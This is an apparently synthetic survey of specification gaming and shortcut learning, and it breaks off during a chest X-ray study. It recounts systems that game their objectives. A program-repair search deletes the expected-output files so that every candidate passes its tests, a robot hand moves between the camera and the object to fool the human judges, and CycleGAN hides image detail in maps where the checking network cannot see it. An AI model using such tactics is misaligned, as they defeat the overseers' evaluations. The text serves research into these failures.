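# Specification gaming and shortcut learning in small models, and whether scale reduces them

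## What counts as an unintended solution

In specification gaming and shortcut learning, a machine learning system can score well on the objective its designers set but fail at the task they intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the course. An image classifier that recognised cows on grassland failed on a cow at the beach because it relied on the grass. Both were narrow systems, and models have grown enormously since. Whether that growth reduces these failures depends on the type of failure and on what has grown.

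### How a system arrives at a solution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which usually start at random values. During training, the network produces an answer for an example, a loss function measures how far that answer is from the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step over a large set of examples. The procedure doesn't depend on why a label is correct, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss.

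In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without labelled answers. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, to collect more total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases from across the field, gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants the house clean and everything in its place. If the reward depends only on how much clutter is visible, the robot can earn it by hiding things under the tables.

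The specification is whatever the designers train or score the system on, such as a reward function, a loss on a dataset, a fitness score in simulated evolution, or a suite of tests for a computer program. An unintended solution is a behaviour or decision rule that does well on the specification but fails to do what the designers wanted.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face and avoided the fairly difficult manoeuvre of picking the block up and placing it.

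Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the reward formula. An agent that exploits a bug in a physics simulator is therefore also gaming its specification, because the designers had assumed, probably without noticing, that the simulated physics was sound. Dharna and colleagues similarly divide their cases into agents that game the training signal and agents that break the intended constraints of the environment.

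Many papers call specification gaming "reward hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the literature's definition: an agent performs well on the proxy reward it trains on (r̂) and poorly on the true reward (r*), which measures what the designer wanted and which the agent usually never receives. Some researchers use the term only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a model that has finished training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies finished models and counts an action as gaming only if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function.

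Both definitions depend on what someone intended, so the category has no sharp boundary. The Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol astonished experts and helped win the game. It was as unforeseen as the upside-down Lego block, but it was welcomed. Krakovna and colleagues place both on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to separate them.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The possible decision rules then form nested sets, each smaller than the one before:

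1. All decision rules, including useless ones. "Answer *star* whenever the picture contains a white pixel" fails even in training, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these fit only those pictures and break down on new ones of exactly the same kind, which is overfitting.
3. Rules that also pass a test on new pictures from the same source. Shape passes. So does location, and so does a count of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
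4. Rules that still hold when the source of the pictures changes, for instance when stars and moons can turn up anywhere and at any size. Of the candidates here, only shape survives.

A shortcut is a solution that works on new data resembling the training data but fails when the data change in ways the intended solution would handle. Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard network with three fully connected layers that had learned to classify pictures by an object's location. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout but did no better than random guessing once location no longer matched the category. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether a network learns a given shortcut therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data.

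The usual test of a model cannot distinguish these rules. Researchers shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and carry the same accidental patterns. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. Training does not directly control the result of such a test because, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, the loss is estimated only on in-distribution data.

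The core feature is the property that defines the right answer, here shape. A spurious feature is one that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use photographs of birds to show that the distinction depends on the task. The background is spurious if the task is to sort landbirds from waterbirds by their anatomy, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird is spurious. The pixels and labels could be identical in both cases. The strength of the correlation doesn't determine which feature is spurious either, since a spurious feature may agree with the label every time.

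### Why an average can hide the failure

More often the spurious feature agrees with the label most of the time, and there are exceptions. The examples on which it agrees form the majority group, and the exceptions form the minority group. Take 1,000 photographs of birds, 950 with the bird in front of its usual background and 50 with the backgrounds swapped, and compare two rules:

| Rule | Majority (950) | Minority (50) | Average |
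|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Uses the bird only, and errs one time in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A rule that uses only the background averages 95% accuracy, five points more than a rule that identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time. Relying on the bird gives a higher average only if the network identifies birds with more than 95% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, reverses the ranking, with 90% for the bird rule and 0% for the background rule.

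Real networks come close to these figures. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the rest on the other background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network did badly on the worst group, but this was not visible in its average accuracy. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. When training continued until the network fitted every training image, the figures rose to 97.3% and 60.0%.

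### What the failures share, and where they differ

In all these cases, several solutions satisfy the specification, and training arrives at one that nobody wanted. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this for classifiers. It defines F* as the set of predictors whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable. Designers who check only that loss cannot pick out the right member of F*, even if F* contains one. Incidental details of training then determine which predictor they get. In the paper's experiments, training runs that differed only in the random seed produced predictors with different shortcuts.

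The two failures have different causes, however. The CoastRunners reward was wrong. Circling earned more than racing, and more practice on the same track would not have changed that, so the remedy is a different reward. In the stars-and-moons problem, every label was right, but the pictures contained nothing to separate shape from location. The remedy there is to add a few pictures with stars in unusual places.

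Specification gaming and shortcut learning are hard to separate in some cases. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around lesions they suspect are cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored lower on the in-distribution test. The labels were fine and the system was an ordinary classifier, yet the specification favoured the wrong rule, much as the boat's reward did. Geirhos and colleagues go further and treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning. A practical way to sort a given case is to ask whether the intended solution would have scored as well as the unintended one. If so, the data did not distinguish the two, and otherwise the specification itself needs repair.

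Goal misgeneralisation falls between specification gaming and shortcut learning. The reward is correct, but the agent pursues something else when conditions change, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level when its coin was elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to proxies that correlate with the reward on the training levels but not later, and they note the resemblance to classifiers that use unreliable features. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish it from specification gaming by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralisation. They also interpret some well-known image shortcuts as goal misgeneralisation. On their account, a classifier that calls an animal a wolf when there is snow in the picture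 has the goal of detecting snow.

Unintended solutions are different from plain incompetence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle. It accumulated negative reward, even though its past rewards were among its inputs, and did worse than an agent moving at random would have. Shah and colleagues' definition therefore requires that the system could carry out the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning.

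Langosco and colleagues define "competent" differently. They compare how probable the agent's path is for an agent that maximises some reward with how probable it is for a policy not optimised for anything. If the first probability is higher on average and the reward is low, the goal has misgeneralised. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that they don't specify how low the reward must be, so borderline cases remain a matter of judgement.

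Overfitting is easier to distinguish because an ordinary held-out test detects it. An overfitted model fails on new examples of the same kind it trained on, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut or a misgeneralised goal passes that test.

### Small models and the meanings of scale

A small or narrow model here means one trained from scratch for a single task, with no general knowledge to draw on. The boat agent, for example, had never encountered a race outside its game. A foundation model, by contrast, learns from a large part of the internet before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Some systems fall in between. The Waterbirds networks did one narrow task but had already been trained on other images.

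"Scale" has at least four meanings in this literature, and for each of them there is a respectable argument in both directions.

Scale can mean more parameters on the same data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) increased the width of an image network from 1 to 96 while keeping the set of celebrity photographs fixed. A larger network may compute a core feature that a smaller one could not. It can also memorise the minority examples individually, and then relying on the shortcut does not increase its training error.

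Scale can also mean pretraining a larger model on a larger and more varied dataset. Such a dataset will include some cows on beaches, and Shah and colleagues list pretraining and greater size among the measures that often make models more robust. Geirhos and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, so adding a few orders of magnitude more data does not eliminate the opportunities for shortcuts.

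For an agent that learns from reward, scale means capability, such as a better algorithm, longer training or finer control. A more capable agent can stack the Lego block properly. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may also find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, and then the poorer one does something closer to what the designer wanted. On this view, even a slight error in the specification matters more as agents improve.

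The most recent meaning of "scale" is the length of the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reason that if exploits are a kind of reflex, and the model's reasoning is broadly in line with what people want, more reasoning should give the model a chance to correct itself. They also consider the possibility that exploits come from deliberate reasoning, in which case more reasoning should produce more exploits.

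Cheating also takes some skill, which complicates comparisons between weak and strong models on any of these measures. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that, before reasoning training, models sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated test settings to exploit them. A low rate of gaming in a weak model may therefore mean only that the model could neither complete the task nor exploit it.

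## Loopholes found by game agents, simulated robots and evolved systems

Even very weak systems can find exploits. Researchers have seen this in simulated creatures made of a few blocks, short programs that copy themselves, and bare electronic circuits. For decades they shared these stories mostly by word of mouth, because a run that went wrong seldom fits into a scientific paper. Three collections have since published many of them.

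### The three collections

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from a field that imitates breeding. A program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each with a fitness function, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. The organisers called for submissions on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Only two of the four groups of stories concern loopholes, one covering fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing and the other covering bugs that the search exploited. The remaining two groups cover resemblances to biology and legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations.

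Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, began her list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 by merging several existing lists into a spreadsheet of 30 examples. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and she checks that it is specification gaming and not just a surprising result. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

The collection by Dharna and colleagues, from August 2026, is a sequel to the first and covers all of machine learning. They collected anecdotes through an open call on social media and in their own networks, and by writing directly to researchers who had already told them a suitable story. Of the 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented and come from the scientists involved. The other ten come from interviews, papers and posts. Some of the 26 are successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

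### Flaws in the scoring rule

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one of the best-known cases, a boat that went in circles. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle there, timed to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% above the human average.

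Dharna and colleagues point out that nobody could have found this flaw by reading the reward formula alone. Giving points for items along a route is a reasonable way to encourage progress if each item can be collected only once. But if the items return and the track has a place to turn around, an agent can keep scoring by circling back to them. With a different layout, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. The collection does not mention a fix.

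Regeneration also created a loophole in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Two small armies fight, and a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The agents are meant to coordinate and defeat the enemy quickly. To give them frequent feedback, the designers rewarded damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. But the units of one race, the Protoss, recover their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, recalls that the agents repeatedly damaged enemy units that they could have destroyed, then let them recover. A destroyed unit has no more points to lose, so the agents could earn more reward by keeping enemies alive. The designers later patched the loophole.

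Peter Whidden ran into a different version of the problem when he trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. The agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward, such as a badge for beating a gym leader, so Whidden added a reward for novelty to make it explore. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was similar enough, the agent received a reward and the program stored the current screen too.

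At first this worked, and the agent quickly left its starting room. Outside, it stopped at a spot in the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their random combinations kept producing screens unlike any in the store, so the agent earned more reward by standing there than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that gets stuck in front of a screen of unpredictable static. Dharna and colleagues add that an agent that perceived only "there are flowers here", rather than individual pixels, would not have got stuck at this spot, though it might have found another source of novelty at that level.

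Whidden could fix his reward with one number, but the dungeon game NetHack had no such easy fix. The goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents achieve this so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

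Much simpler evolved systems also exploit loopholes in how they are scored. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored them by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims then let each creature settle before the measurement began, which removed the advantage of starting tall.

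The program-repair system GenProg evolves changes to faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. One faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, that candidate and all the others received perfect scores. When processor use was limited, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The researchers had to revise the fitness function or forbid certain actions before they got working repairs.

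### Flaws in the environment

The deleted files were part of the test environment, and many exploits depend on the environment in this way. In these cases the score may describe the goal accurately, but the environment allows a way to reach it that the designers had not considered.

At OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. In the first version, the floor had no edge. The hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards with it indefinitely, so the seekers never saw them. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalized agents for leaving it.

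After that, both teams developed the kind of strategy the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked entrances with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over walls. Each team then found a way to exploit the physics. Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues describe a fix for the endless floor but not for these two exploits.

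The StarCraft benchmark also had a loophole of this kind. Jakob Foerster recalls that in early experiments the rewards rose steadily and the team took this for progress. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw units running out of the zone where the agents controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's fairly competent built-in computer player took over, and the agents had learned to let it fight for them. The designers changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over.

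Some researchers train agents in a world model, a learned imitation of a game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for the shooting game Doom from two neural networks, one that compresses each frame into a short code and another that predicts how the code changes from moment to moment. They then trained a very small controller entirely inside this world model. In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the imitation monsters from firing at all during some runs. When a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball disappear.

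Nothing like that happens in the real game. The controller scored well in the imitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a policy will fail in the real one. They give two reasons for the exploit. First, the controller received the model's internal state as input, which a player of the real game never sees, so it could look for ways to steer the game engine directly. Second, a world model is unreliable in situations far from its training data, so a search for high scores tends to end up in those situations.

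Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for putting less stress on the plane and pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress. A team at the University of Freiburg later applied evolution strategies, a simple evolutionary method, to the Atari game Q*bert. The search found a sequence of moves that left the first level's platforms blinking while the score kept rising, which raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

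In work reported in 2002, Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit rather than a simulated one. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. To force an unusual design, they removed the capacitors that normally set the frequency and let the search connect transistors through a grid of switches. The fitness function rewarded producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and staying steady. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

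The circuit was working as a radio. Tracks on the board acted as an antenna and picked up waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the transistors amplified them. The scoring rule also contributed, because it rewarded a strong signal even when the signal was noise, and it sampled the output for only two milliseconds, over which some of the waves looked stable. The search could not have produced this solution in a simulation with no radio waves.

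### A human judge

A natural response to these loopholes is to let a person decide what counts as success. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person occasionally watched two short video clips of the agent and chose the better one, and the system inferred a reward from these choices. People judging simulated robots had written instructions to "select the one in which better things happen" and to consider only events they had seen in the clip.

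One task was to grasp an object with a robotic hand. The judges saw the scene from a single camera, which gave them little information about depth. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. A judge who followed the guidance faithfully would still have preferred these clips, because they appeared to show success. The team solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate, but the objective still depended on what looked right to the judges.

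### A side channel between networks

The last of these cases, CycleGAN, translates between two kinds of image and involves no agent or reward. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. CycleGAN trains two such pairs together, one for each direction of translation. A rule called cycle consistency also requires that an image translated into the other style and back match the original.

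Chu and colleagues (2017) studied a CycleGAN that turned aerial photographs into maps and then reconstructed the photographs from those maps. The network was meant to learn which parts of a photograph correspond to which parts of a map. A photograph contains far more detail than a map, so much of that detail should have been lost, but the reconstructions kept more of it than expected. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed only plain grey at that spot.

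The network had encoded the dots in the grey as a faint, high-frequency pattern that people cannot see. The map looked enough like a map to pass the network that checked it, and it carried enough hidden detail to rebuild the photograph, as the cycle rule required. Neither check prevented the first translator from passing extra information to the second inside the map. Chu and colleagues also showed that the cycle rule makes CycleGAN especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small deliberate changes to an image to control the output.

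### Closing one loophole may leave another

Most of these flaws look easy to fix individually, and often they were. Whidden changed a threshold and Sims added a settling period, but such fixes remove only the exploits they address.

In the two StarCraft cases, the agents exploited separate flaws. They farmed shields because of how the reward counted damage, and they left the zone of control because of what happened at its edge, so a perfect repair of the damage reward would not have fixed the edge. The order in which the agents found these flaws matters less, and accounts of it don't quite agree. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents left the zone after the designers had patched the shield loophole, while Foerster places the escape in the first experiments, which ran without extra rewards for partial progress.

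In one case from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Peter Krcah bred block creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still. He changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better without jumping. They had a heavy top on a long thin pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

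Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms, which are self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster while he studied how they cope with high mutation rates. In his first attempt, he paused the system after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

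Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and they now evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then use the tasks to copy faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

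Repeated patching sometimes fails. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model to rule this out, the search found another arrangement that scored extremely well but broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

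### What a catalogue can and cannot establish

The collections do show that the behaviour doesn't depend on one training method, since it appears with reinforcement learning, with several kinds of evolutionary search and in image networks that receive no reward. Different methods sometimes produce much the same trick. An evolutionary search for varied ways of walking produced a six-legged robot that turned over and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air. Years later, Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a method that includes reinforcement learning, and removed the usual rule that ends a run when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell down and moved forward on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

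An exploit can also require less of a system than the intended task. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reshuffled the answers every generation so that evolution could not build them in. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison had always been presented in turn, so a network could score perfectly by eating every second object, and even a very small network could do this. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

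The three collections cannot show how often such things happen, because none records how many systems behaved as expected. Lehman and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues asked for surprising stories, while Krakovna merged existing lists of gaming cases and invited people to add more. Lehman and colleagues then kept about a third of what they received, and the call from Dharna and colleagues asked especially for behaviour that "could be seen as unsafe". Published papers do not fill the gap, because by convention they report only the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common surprises are, but leave this to future work.

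Some exploits are missing from the catalogues because nobody noticed them. Foerster's team was satisfied with the rising rewards until they looked at what the units were doing. Krcah's creatures earned record jumping scores by toppling over. A group that checked only the scores would have reported a success, and the case would never have been catalogued. So both the number of exploits and the number of runs are unknown.

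Suppose researchers train 1,000 small agents, 50 of which find a loophole, and 100 large agents, 20 of which do. If they report every loophole, the catalogue contains 50 small cases and 20 large ones, so gaming looks like a problem of small systems even though the rate is 5% for small agents and 20% for large ones. With other numbers, the catalogue could make gaming look like a problem of large systems when small ones do it more often. Likewise, the growth of Krakovna's list from 30 entries to around 60 in two years doesn't show whether agents were gaming more often. The list could just as easily have grown because more people had heard of it.

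The three collections are also not independent. Krakovna's list drew on the stories Lehman had gathered, and Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all co-wrote the 2026 collection. Krakovna's work and the 2026 collection both include CoastRunners and the robotic hand. The collections also differ on what counts as an exploit. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow-walking robot among the unexpected but valid solutions, while Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit.

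The explanations also deserve some caution, since most were reconstructed after the event. One case in the newest collection is a robotics experiment with PAIRED, a method in which one network designs training tasks that should be hard for one agent and easy for another. The designing network was rewarded for the gap between the two agents' scores, and it widened that gap by applying noticeably stronger forces to the first agent than to the second. Dharna and colleagues describe this as collusion, but the researchers never fully established how the network told the two agents apart.

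The same limits apply to the collection's claim that large pretrained models "supercharge" such failures, because the evidence is again a set of selected stories. The newer stories involve larger models partly because people now use larger models. To test whether size itself makes a difference, researchers would have to train weak and strong systems on the same flawed objective and count every run, including those with no failures.

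## Shortcuts learned from training data, and how they were exposed

Shortcuts are easier to measure than loopholes in games, because researchers can test one trained model on two sets of examples and compare its error rates. The shortcut still works on an ordinary held-out test, so the second set must be a different kind of test. Researchers have removed the core feature to see whether the model remains accurate, used examples in which the core and spurious features point to different answers, tested the model on data from a new site, or examined which parts of the input drive its output. These methods support different conclusions, and researchers needed more than one of them in several famous cases.

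### Taking away the core feature

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The answer is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. The hypothesis alone should reveal almost nothing about the answer, which depends on both sentences.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) tested whether a model could learn to predict the label without seeing the premise. It used SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets whose hypotheses came from crowd workers. The model was right about 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI. Always picking the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI.

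The workers' habits explain most of this. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people" on the dock without giving their genders. The neutral one adds that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one contains the word "not". Workers wrote this way so often that vague nouns, purpose clauses and negations became clues to the label.

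*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only the hypotheses did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. The paper recommends comparing every new model with a version trained without premises, and researchers still train such baselines. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, to predict the probability of each of the three labels from the hypothesis alone. If this model is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the improvement must come from the hypothesis.

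*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a similar test for images, in which networks check collections of chest X-rays for particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate COVID-19 images from the others better than chance, the collection contains the shortcut that network checks for. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

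These findings show that a model could score well on the datasets without using the core feature, but a model that receives both sentences may still use the premise. A poor score from the hypothesis-only baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts in a dataset, because the baseline cannot detect clues that depend on both sentences, such as how many words they share.

### Setting the features against each other

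In MultiNLI, when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models relied on this clue, so they built a test set, HANS, in which it often gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it.

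HANS also tests for two narrower versions of the rule. A model using the first accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise, so it wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". A model using the second accepts a hypothesis only if it is a complete phrase in the premise, but still wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Half of the examples are entailments, so random guessing scores 50%.

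The models in the study, which included BERT, one of the best language models of the time, were trained on MultiNLI and did well on its test set. On HANS, they got nearly all the entailments right but scored far below 50% on the non-entailments. If the models had merely found the sentences hard to parse, they should have made mistakes in both directions. Nearly all their mistakes were false predictions of entailment, as expected of models that rely on shared words. Later models with more pretraining have done better.

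The same method exposed the shortcut in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the training levels, so going to the end earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. Agents missed the coin less often if its position had been random in even a small share of the training levels.

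A conflict test shows which of two features a model follows when they disagree. This is direct evidence about that particular model, which a hypothesis-only baseline does not provide. But researchers have to suspect the right feature first, and several rules may explain the result. For example, when the coin moved, an agent that had learned to run right would behave the same way as one that had learned to look for the final wall.

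### Moving to another site

Researchers who don't know which feature to suspect can test a model on data collected somewhere else and see whether accuracy drops. In the opening example of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside. Three photographs can only illustrate the problem, so Beery and colleagues measured it with camera traps.

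A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when it senses heat or motion, so the background hardly changes between its images. Beery and colleagues used a dataset of 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on images that ten cameras took on even days, then tested it on odd-day images from the same cameras and on images from nine new ones. They repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to the animal.

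| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |

The error more than doubled at new locations in both versions. The mix of species was similar at the old and new locations, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. Adding more training pictures from the old locations barely helped. When Beery and colleagues trained on all of the cropped images instead of a quarter of them, accuracy at new locations rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

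The network may have recognised animals by their background, but a new location also brings different lighting and sometimes a different type of camera, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Cropping out most of the background cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background did matter. But the relative increase in error was larger on the cropped images, so something else about the new locations probably contributed too. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the experiment's images with pictures from the Serengeti to study how well recognition carries over from one region to another.

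Moving a medical model to another hospital is a similar change. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

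A network trained to detect pneumonia in pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The gap arose from the pooling, because the labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of NIH images. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then trained a second network only to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The token wasn't necessary, however, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

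Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital can't help, the pooled model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of its 0.931 on the two hospitals combined therefore came from telling them apart. In Indiana, it scored 0.815, higher than the models trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although these estimates are rough because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. So the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly reflects an inflated first score and doesn't show that pooling made the model worse at finding pneumonia in a new hospital.

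To test the cause directly, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

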